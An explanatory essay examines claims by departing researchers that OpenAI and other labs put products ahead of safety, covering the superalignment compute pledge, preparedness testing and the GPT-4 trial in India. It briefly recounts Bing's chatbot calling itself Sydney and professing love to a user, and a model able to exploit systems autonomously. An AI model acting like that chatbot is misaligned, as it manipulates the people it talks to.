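# Departing Researchers' Claim That AI Labs Put Products Ahead of Safety

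## What the charge says and how it can be checked

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment at OpenAI and complained on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to solve that problem for AI more capable than humans. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered his post on 17 May, the day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Other researchers leaving frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have since made the same charge, that an AI developer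 let products, revenue or competition take priority over safety work.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in February 2026 when safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit with public warnings. That September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that his post, along with calls for a slowdown from AI company chief executives in the following days, drew a surge of public attention. When David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October, he called his own announcement "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. The complaint also predates Leike's post, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly over how it handled safety.

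The number of departures is weak evidence by itself, so it matters what each person alleged. Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week as Leike, but Goldman and Kahn reported that he expressed confidence in his farewell post that the company would make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and good for people. AGI means roughly a system that does every kind of mental work at least as well as a person. Two co-founders of xAI also left their company in the February 2026 week, with what Tech Brew (2026) called amicable-sounding farewells.

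### Four versions of the charge

"Products ahead of safety" can mean at least four things, and evidence that would settle one of them may be useless for another.

The charge can mean that safety teams lacked people, money or compute (the processing capacity needed to train, run and study AI models). Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Budgets, headcounts and computing logs would show whether a team was short of resources, but they are internal to the company. Outsiders can sometimes compare the complaint with a public promise. OpenAI, for example, had pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the superalignment team, according to a summary by the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

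The claim that tests lacked time is easier to check. A safety evaluation is a test, usually before release, of whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do it. The dates when the testers got access and when the model went on sale are matters of fact. If the developer brought in a third-party evaluator (an outside body that tests models or examines safety practices), someone outside the company also knows the first date. Whether the gap was long enough is a judgement that depends on the test. An automated quiz may take an afternoon, while finding out how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory takes far longer.

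The claim that a company bypassed or weakened its own rules combines two separate accusations. Anyone can check for weakening by comparing versions of a company's published policies. At OpenAI, the current example is the Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. The company issued a second version in April 2025, and in August 2026 it was preparing another, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). People can still disagree about whether a change weakens a policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split an older category, "Model Autonomy", into parts. It put AI self-improvement among the risks the company tracks most closely and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list for further research. One reason OpenAI gave for the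 move was that it did not yet understand those threats well enough. A critic could call this a demotion, while OpenAI could call it a reorganization. Bypassing a rule that is still in force is a clearer offence but much harder to detect, since the proof would be in internal approvals.

The last meaning is that leaders had the wrong motives. Zoë Hitzig, the OpenAI researcher who left in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, came near to this when she wrote that the ad business creates "strong incentives to override its own rules". But that is a forecast about incentives, and it could be true even if everyone at OpenAI meant well. Coxon's warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" is closer to an accusation of bad faith, or at least of recklessness. Records seldom settle such claims. The Lawfare article, for example, concludes from the end of the superalignment team that OpenAI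 apparently no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. But OpenAI may instead have thought the work belonged in its wider research groups, which is where Bloomberg reported that it went. An internal message in which an executive gave the reason would help establish the motive, which otherwise has to be inferred.

### From training to release

Where could commercial pressure do its damage? That depends on the steps between an unfinished model and the public, and OpenAI's published rules show the usual order. (Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and which also ties development and release to safeguards.)

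The first step is training, in which engineers fit a model to vast amounts of text and then use reinforcement learning to adjust it towards answers and actions that earn a high score. Training the next product, serving paying customers and running safety experiments can compete for the same chips, so a safety team can run short of computing time at this step. Stopping a run is also expensive, but eWeek reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to strengthen safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of this kind. It called the full standard of aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star", which suggests that it does not yet meet that standard.

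AI companies usually use a model internally before they sell it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and treats each as a separate stage for applying safeguards. Internal use matters to the charge because the public does not see it, and a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to let its own engineers use the new model early.

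Safety evaluations run during development and again before release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests for dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it would meaningfully help a novice (anyone with basic technical training) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model is "Critical" if it poses a new kind of threat, such as by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel biological or chemical threat. Safeguards for a Critical model must be in place during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient at that level.

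A test result can delay the company by months, but only if it is above the threshold. Hurry makes this imbalance worse, because rushed tests mostly err by producing scores that are too low. A tester with two days will miss abilities that a tester with two months would have found in the same model. OpenAI responded to a faster release schedule by favouring tests that "scale", with occasional deeper examinations to validate them. That might simply be efficient, or it might be how thorough testing gets cut back, and the policy text alone does not settle which.

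At the sign-off stage, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend approving deployment, doing further evaluation or strengthening the protections. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Commercial pressure can influence this stage without anyone breaking a rule, because the leaders who make the decision are also responsible for revenue and launch dates, and the policy allows them to overrule the group. A former employee who complains that leaders ignored the safety group may therefore be describing something the policy openly allows.

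Developers publish a system card (some companies call it a model card) with a model to report on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, reports that the company was treating all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none of them reached High in self-improvement. System cards are the best public record for checking many of the departing researchers' claims because they are dated and list tests, but they are also the company's own account. Readers can easily tell when a card is late, but they can notice a missing test only if they know it should have been run.

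Releasing a model involves deciding which customers get it, through which products, and with which safeguards. A rival's launch gives a lab a strong reason to widen access sooner. Test results can also raise the requirements for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

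### The companies' answer

The general reply to the charge is that releasing AI systems in steps is a way of doing safety work. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from about March 2025, makes this case. If AGI were to arrive in one sudden jump, the post argues, the weaker systems before it would only be practice, and it would be prudent to treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says it did this with GPT‑2, an early language model that it withheld at first for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. On that view, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from how people use and misuse the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems in steps and strengthening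 safeguards as problems appear.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post subtly pushed the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Robinson put it more briefly in October 2026, saying "The time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

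Learning from use is sensible when a failed release would do little harm and the company could repair it, and it may well find problems that no laboratory test would. But OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. If a model helped to start an epidemic, the developer could not undo the harm by learning from the release. OpenAI's own rules therefore require safeguards before such models are released. The company also wrote in 2025 that it might restrict future models to trusted users or controlled settings if the risks became unacceptable. If both sides accept this, they disagree mostly about whether the tests before release are good enough, which depends on the resources and time given to them.

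A company that sincerely believed in iterative deployment would release early to learn from use, so the fast releases that critics like to cite are not, on their own, evidence of neglect. It would be evidence if a company broke a promise of compute for safety work, or went ahead with a release after its own testers had asked for more time.

The companies' other defence is that products bring in the revenue that pays for safety research. The premise is reasonable. Hitzig, who resigned over advertising, does not think ads are bad in themselves, since models are expensive to run and ads create revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). But the defence works only to the extent that the money reaches the safety teams, so a company that wants to rely on it should be able to say what share of its revenue they receive.

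### Five questions for each case

A resignation post mixes what the writer saw, what the writer concluded and, often, a good deal of feeling. The same five questions help separate these, whoever wrote the post.

1. What exactly does the speaker allege? "Safety came second" is too loose to test. "The team did not get the compute that the company had promised" is not.
2. Did the speaker see it? Someone who wrote the safety reports knows how those reports came about. The same person may have only hearsay about a conversation between the chief executive and the board.
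3. Can an outsider check it? Publication dates and policy texts are open to anyone. Compute logs are not, though a court or a regulator could demand them.
4. Has anyone confirmed it? Agreement is weaker than confirmation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. That is striking from people who still have jobs to lose, but it corroborates an opinion about danger and not any particular event.
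5. What did the company reply? It can deny the event, or admit it and defend the decision. It can also answer with a general statement about how much it cares for safety, which leaves the allegation exactly where it was.

Leike's posts make a good trial run, because a few short phrases contain nearly every kind of claim.

| Leike's words | What records could show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
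| "struggling for compute" | How much the team requested, how much it received, and what OpenAI had promised | How much the research needed |
| "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" about "core priorities" | Messages and meeting notes from the dispute | Who had the priorities right |
| Safety "processes" took a back seat | Whether reviews took place, when, and whether leaders followed them | How much process a product needs |
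| Safety "culture" took a back seat | Staff surveys, at best | Nearly all of it |
| OpenAI is overdue in getting "incredibly serious" about AGI | Very little | How serious is serious enough |

Leike was well placed to judge several of these claims. He ran the team that needed the compute, and he was a party to the disagreement with the leadership, so he witnessed it directly but also had a stake in it. On the culture of the whole company, he had one senior person's view. The compute claim is the most promising one in the table to check, because OpenAI had pledged a specific percentage. But the wording of the pledge matters a great deal, because 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI already had is a much smaller promise than 20 percent of everything it would go on to acquire, and a promise with a distant deadline is hard to break in the first year.

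## Jan Leike and the compute promised to the superalignment team

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, just after Sutskever announced that he was leaving, Leike posted "I resigned" on X (Fortune, 2024). He explained why that Friday in a longer thread. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, earlier that week.

### What Leike wrote

Leike's main complaint in the thread was about OpenAI's priorities. He had disagreed with its leaders about them "for quite some time", until the dispute reached a breaking point. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place in the world to research the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*, he wanted the company to put much more of its capacity into preparing for and securing the next generations of models.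 He did not describe any particular decision, so an outsider cannot tell what caused the final break or whose argument was stronger.

Leike was more specific about compute, but his complaint was more modest than many retellings suggest. He wrote that over "the past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was "sometimes" short of compute, which made the research harder and harder to do. He did not mention the 20 percent pledge, which reporters later connected to his complaint. He knew of the pledge, because he had posted in July 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

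The line about "shiny products" covers a longer period, "the past years", and is about safety culture and processes. Leike did not write that products had taken his team's compute, though readers naturally connect this criticism of the whole company with his report of a shortage because the two appear close together in the thread.

Goldman and Kahn quote Leike's closing message to the people staying at OpenAI, in which he told them that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them. So although he joined Anthropic later that month, he did not describe OpenAI as beyond repair.

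### Whether Sutskever made the same charge

Press accounts often treat Leike's and Sutskever's exits as one protest. The Decoder, for example, wrote that both fitted earlier rumours of unrest inside OpenAI over commercialization and rapid growth. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, was more careful and described only Leike as leaving "explicitly in protest". He still counted both exits as signs that OpenAI had turned against safety. He argued that OpenAI had the best models to study and plenty of money, so anyone who took AI risk seriously would give up a job there only if the company had plainly abandoned safety work.

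That argument works better for Leike than for Sutskever, who had another reason to leave. In November 2023, Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave him the news himself. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever posted that he "deeply regretted" his part in it. Altman came back and Sutskever lost his board seat. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever never returned to work after that, although he did not formally leave until May. People familiar with the superalignment team told Kahn that he had no access to its work in those months and no role in directing it. He was therefore not in a position to witness the period Leike complained about.

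He didn't make the charge when he left, either. His farewell post expressed confidence in OpenAI, which may have been sincere or merely polite, but nobody can fairly quote it as support for Leike.

Sutskever's recorded criticism of OpenAI is mostly about Altman's honesty. Details emerged in 2026, partly through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever testified in May that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the directors about Altman's conduct, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). One of his memos opened with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying", according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. The directors who tried to remove Altman also alleged that he had deceived them about safety protocols.

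Sutskever also told the court that the superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He and Leike seem to have agreed on the work's importance. But Sutskever did not say there that the company had deprived the team of resources for the sake of products, so his testimony should not count as corroboration of Leike's claim on that point.

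### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced the superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023 and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on aligning superintelligence. Nearly every phrase in that commitment affects how much compute OpenAI owed.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which presumably included chips it had ordered. The promise did not cover compute it would acquire later, so summaries that leave out the date make it sound larger than it was.

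The promised compute was for a narrower purpose than safety in general. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. On a natural reading, then, compute for testing the next ChatGPT would not have counted toward the promise.

It is less clear who was meant to receive the compute. The top of the post announced the new team and the compute for "this effort" together, which is why so many people, including Salib, took it as a promise to the team. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Under that wording, OpenAI could have given some of the compute to other teams without breaking its promise, as long as they used it to work on aligning superintelligence.

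The post does not give a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the share. It could have meant 20 percent each year, or 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with the bulk in the last year.

How much compute OpenAI owed the team by May 2024 depends heavily on the delivery schedule, as an invented example shows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 2,400 units of compute by July 2023, where a unit is a fixed amount of work done by its chips. Twenty percent of that is 480 units, due by July 2027. If OpenAI handed them over evenly, it owed 10 units a month, or about 100 by May 2024, ten months in. If it planned to hand over 1 percent of the 2,400 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 percent in the fourth, it owed 24 units in the first year, or about 20 by May 2024.

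If the promise had instead covered a growing total that reached 12,000 units by July 2027, OpenAI would have had to provide 2,400 units by then. Spread evenly, that is 50 units a month, or about 500 by May 2024. With the same delay as before, OpenAI would provide a twentieth of the 2,400 units in each of the first three years, which is 120 a year, or about 100 by May 2024.

| Reading of the pledge (all figures invented) | Total due by July 2027 | Due by May 2024, spread evenly | Due by May 2024, loaded towards the end |
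|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 stock of 2,400 units | 480 | 100 | 20 |
| 20% of a total that grows to 12,000 units | 2,400 | 500 | 100 |

If the promise meant 20 percent in every year, it would come to 480 units a year from the 2023 stock, and 400 units by May 2024. That reading makes sense if secured compute means chips that keep running year after year, and less sense if it means a supply that the company uses up.

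The words "secured to date" rule out the bottom row. The text doesn't settle which of the two figures in the top row is right, but OpenAI's research plan is weak evidence in the company's favour. The team was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a human at this kind of research, and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Under that plan, the team would need most of its chips late. But OpenAI had given itself those same four years to solve the core technical problem. If most of the compute arrived in the final year, the team would have had very little time to use it.

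### What the team received

Kahn's article appeared on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's thread. It relies on about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They told him they feared losing their jobs or the OpenAI shares they had earned, which the company's exit agreements allowed it to take back from critics.

According to these sources, OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The superalignment team drew on the ordinary research budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and received far less than 20 percent. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for unforeseen projects. Leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI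 did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Even so, in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for humans controlling an AI smarter than they are. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All of the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is good evidence of how little compute the team had, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. If the compute had been spread evenly over the four-year commitment, the team would have received only about a fifth of it after ten months, or roughly 4 percent of what OpenAI had secured. The refused requests are more damaging because they show that the team was ready to use more compute and that leaders declined to provide it. This makes it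 hard to argue that OpenAI was saving the compute until researchers needed it.

The New Yorker gave a more exact figure in 2026. According to Tech Brew, it reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not identify who supplied the figure or what it is a percentage of. The investigation drew on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former head of safety at OpenAI who now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes cannot be the source of the figure, because they date from his time at OpenAI, which ended long before the superalignment team existed.

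If the figure means 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 stock, the team in the invented example received between 24 and 48 units. That is less than half of the 100 due on an even schedule, but more than the 20 due on the delayed one. The same figure can therefore support both the accusation that OpenAI defaulted on its promise and the claim that it was on track. The hardware's age makes the case somewhat worse for the company, because older chips do less work in an hour and can struggle with the largest models. If the figure came from counting chips, the team's share of useful compute was even smaller.

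### How OpenAI replied

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post on Saturday 18 May. They thanked him and acknowledged that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based on close feedback, rigorous testing, strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

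Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* highlighted the last paragraph of their response, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" could help. Neowin took this to mean that they preferred testing safety on actual products as they developed them to trying to anticipate a hypothetical future system. Kahn read it similarly.

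If that reading is right, the reply confirms a good part of what Leike wrote about priorities. The superalignment team existed to work on systems that nobody had built yet, but the company's two most senior leaders were explaining why they would concentrate on current models. That choice can be defended, and OpenAI later did so at length under the name of iterative deployment. But in the lines that Axios, Neowin and Kahn quoted, the two leaders don't deny that the team had run short of compute.

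In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, they asked the company to describe the steps it was taking to honour the 20 percent commitment or, if it was not going to honour it, to state what percentage of its compute did go to safety research.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He described the promise as 20 percent of computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so by answering yes he did not have to give it.

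The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20 percent of its compute to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. This differs somewhat from OpenAI's July 2023 post, which did leave room for other teams, but promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of current products as separate work. Under Altman's version, tests and safeguards for ChatGPT could count towards the total, which makes 20 percent far easier to reach. Altman also left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, that would commit OpenAI to a share of a much larger and growing total, though he may have been writing loosely.

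### Where the compute went

If everything Kahn's sources told him is correct, OpenAI either broke its promise or put off most of it, and its leaders refused compute to a team they had publicly described as vital. That would not show that the compute went to products.

OpenAI had many other uses for its chips. Serving ChatGPT is a product use, but training the next large model is harder to classify, because the company sells the result and also regards building AGI as its mission. Other research groups wanted chips too, including some working on safety. Kahn's sources described what the superalignment team failed to get, but not who got it instead, and his article doesn't compare the team with others. If leaders were refusing everyone's flex requests, the refusals would be a sign of scarcity, although a team that had been publicly promised compute might reasonably have expected high priority.

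The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five of them backed Leike's account and told Kahn that access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its share of compute. This suggests office politics as a cause. Sutskever had tried to fire Altman and failed, and his team then lost out, possibly for reasons unrelated to products.

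One source objected that the shortage dated from the team's beginning. If so, the failed coup cannot be the whole explanation, and it looks more likely that OpenAI's leaders never gave the pledge much priority when they allocated chips. Both accounts could be true if the allocation was small in 2023 and then shrank or became harder to increase in 2024. Leike's phrase "the past few months" fits the majority's account better, but he was describing when things got hard, which may not be when the problems started.

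OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would settle most of this dispute, particularly alongside a list of every team's flex requests and the reasons for each refusal. If these records showed that leaders moved capacity from alignment research to a product launch, they would prove the strongest version of the charge in this case. Without them, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that OpenAI promised to prioritize alignment research but did not allocate chips accordingly.

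The deadline in the 2023 post is July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it is keeping its promise, but it has disbanded the team it created to do the work.

### The safety teams after May 2024

When Leike left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the superalignment team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company, Kahn reported. On 27 May it announced a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across OpenAI's projects. The committee's work does not replace the superalignment team's research, which used experiments to find out how to control a superintelligent system. Fortune (2024) nonetheless described the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one.

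More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. Goldman (2024) reported his estimate that August in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Those who had left included the co-founder John Schulman and researchers such as Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jonathan Uesato.

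The man who made the estimate knew the group well and still had friends in it, but he had left four months earlier and was a critic of the company. He also decided who counted as an AGI safety researcher. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", but did not confirm or correct the count. The figure also measures only how many of an existing group had left. OpenAI could have hired others to do similar work, so the drop from 30 to 16 does not show that the company halved its safety effort.

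The reasons for leaving are less certain than the number of people who left. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" and suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, though he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. A researcher might well leave over that pressure even with enough compute. Some earlier exits do not fit the pattern of resigning in protest. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, for leaking information.

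In OpenAI's favor, Kokotajlo added that some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Goldman also noted that several prominent AI scientists, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered the fear of an AI catastrophe overblown, so they would not see a smaller AGI safety group as a great loss. Their view is relevant to whether OpenAI needed these researchers, but not to whether it kept its promises to them.

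OpenAI closed another group that autumn. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, told colleagues that he was leaving and that the company would distribute most of his team among other teams. The group had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Brundage gave the freedom to publish as a main reason for leaving. He was less critical of OpenAI than Leike had been, and wrote warmly about much of its continuing work. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

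By 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparable), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." The representative's confused reply is poor evidence about OpenAI's research, and work can continue after the team that did it is closed. Altman's answer is harder to dismiss because he didn't name aספecific problem, team, deadline or share of compute, as OpenAI had done three years earlier.

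## Former OpenAI staff on the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Leike did not connect his complaint to any particular model's release, but other OpenAI staff did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Unnamed insiders said that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into a week to meet a launch date. These claims are easier to check than a claim about culture because approvals and test periods leave records. Microsoft and OpenAI each later admitted part of the claim against them.

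### The test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine, so a new model can reach the public through either company. Their joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to cover releases by both.

Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK government's AI safety summit. The policy database AGORA lists the paper as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* and dates it to 26 October 2023. A model that reached any of the capability levels the companies had agreed on had to be reviewed before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a further product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the process in 2021 and had since used it on several models, including GPT-4.

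Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023, and that he was told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

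Much of this was second-hand, based on what colleagues believed and what someone had told Kokotajlo. He worked on governance and forecast AI progress for OpenAI, and he did not claim in the article to have sat on the board or read its files. His own observation was that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean that the board had no real power or that the models of the time were harmless enough to pass.

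A better way to judge a review board is by how it reacts when someone bypasses it. If Kokotajlo was right that the board did not pursue the matter, its inaction reflects worse on OpenAI than Microsoft's original test does, because OpenAI shared responsibility for the board.

### What Microsoft denied and later confirmed

News outlets had already reported on an Indian trial by then. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have used Bing's chatbot months before February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which it called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Microsoft told Semafor that month that it had started testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. In that statement, Microsoft did not specify which model the testers were using two years later.

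Microsoft was much more definite in 2024, when its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. This is a little hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own 2023 paper, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021. Perhaps the process came first and the board got its name and membership later. In that case Kokotajlo may have used the wrong name for the body that Microsoft bypassed, but Microsoft still had a review to complete.

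The story resurfaced in April 2026 in the New Yorker's investigation of Altman. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took aside Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there before completing a required safety review. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time.

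Microsoft changed its account after the New Yorker article appeared, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, published by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. It reports that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. If so, Kokotajlo was right about the model and Shaw's denial was false. But Madhyamam does not quote Microsoft's statement, or report that the company also admitted skipping the review.

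The evidence for the missing approval is still testimony from people at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Hilton are not fully independent witnesses, since they signed the same open letter in 2024 and may have heard the story from the same colleagues. The employee's question to McCauley is better evidence. The employee was already calling the incident a breach before the board fight of November 2023, long before Kokotajlo went public, so Kokotajlo can't have made it up for his campaign.

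It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders at the time. Both details would help OpenAI's case. The second could also explain Altman's silence, because he could not have told the directors about a test he did not know about. When he found out therefore matters a lot, but neither account gives a date.

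Kokotajlo's own account became firmer over time. In August 2024 he and William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders to support SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of frontier models to publish safety protocols and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed the bill. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) states that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures."

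Saunders and Kokotajlo's sentence omitted the qualifiers "some employees believed" and "was told", as well as the mention of Microsoft, all of which had appeared two months earlier. A legislator reading it would naturally assume that OpenAI itself had released the model. They linked to the New York Times article and offered no new evidence. They seem to have been right about GPT-4, but in August 2024 they claimed more certainty than the evidence they gave could support.

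The incident is still the clearest example from this period of a company bypassing a safety rule in force. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put a product ahead of safety, because Microsoft owned the product and nobody has published a message in which someone at either company explains why the test could not wait.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

The complaint about GPT-4o concerns OpenAI's own launch of the model. The Washington Post reported the complaint in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously. It had since adopted the Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it.

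The Post's sources gave few exact dates, but the order of events is fairly clear.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | A member of the preparedness team warns company leaders, including Mira Murati, that time for testing will be tight, and they agree on a fallback plan |
| A few weeks before the launch | The team starts "dry runs" |
| Before testing starts | OpenAI invites employees to a party to celebrate the model |
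| One week, exact days not reported | The team runs the evaluations |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 14 to 17 May | Sutskever and Leike announce that they are leaving, and Leike publishes his criticism |
| July | The Post publishes its report, and OpenAI says it will allow more time in future |

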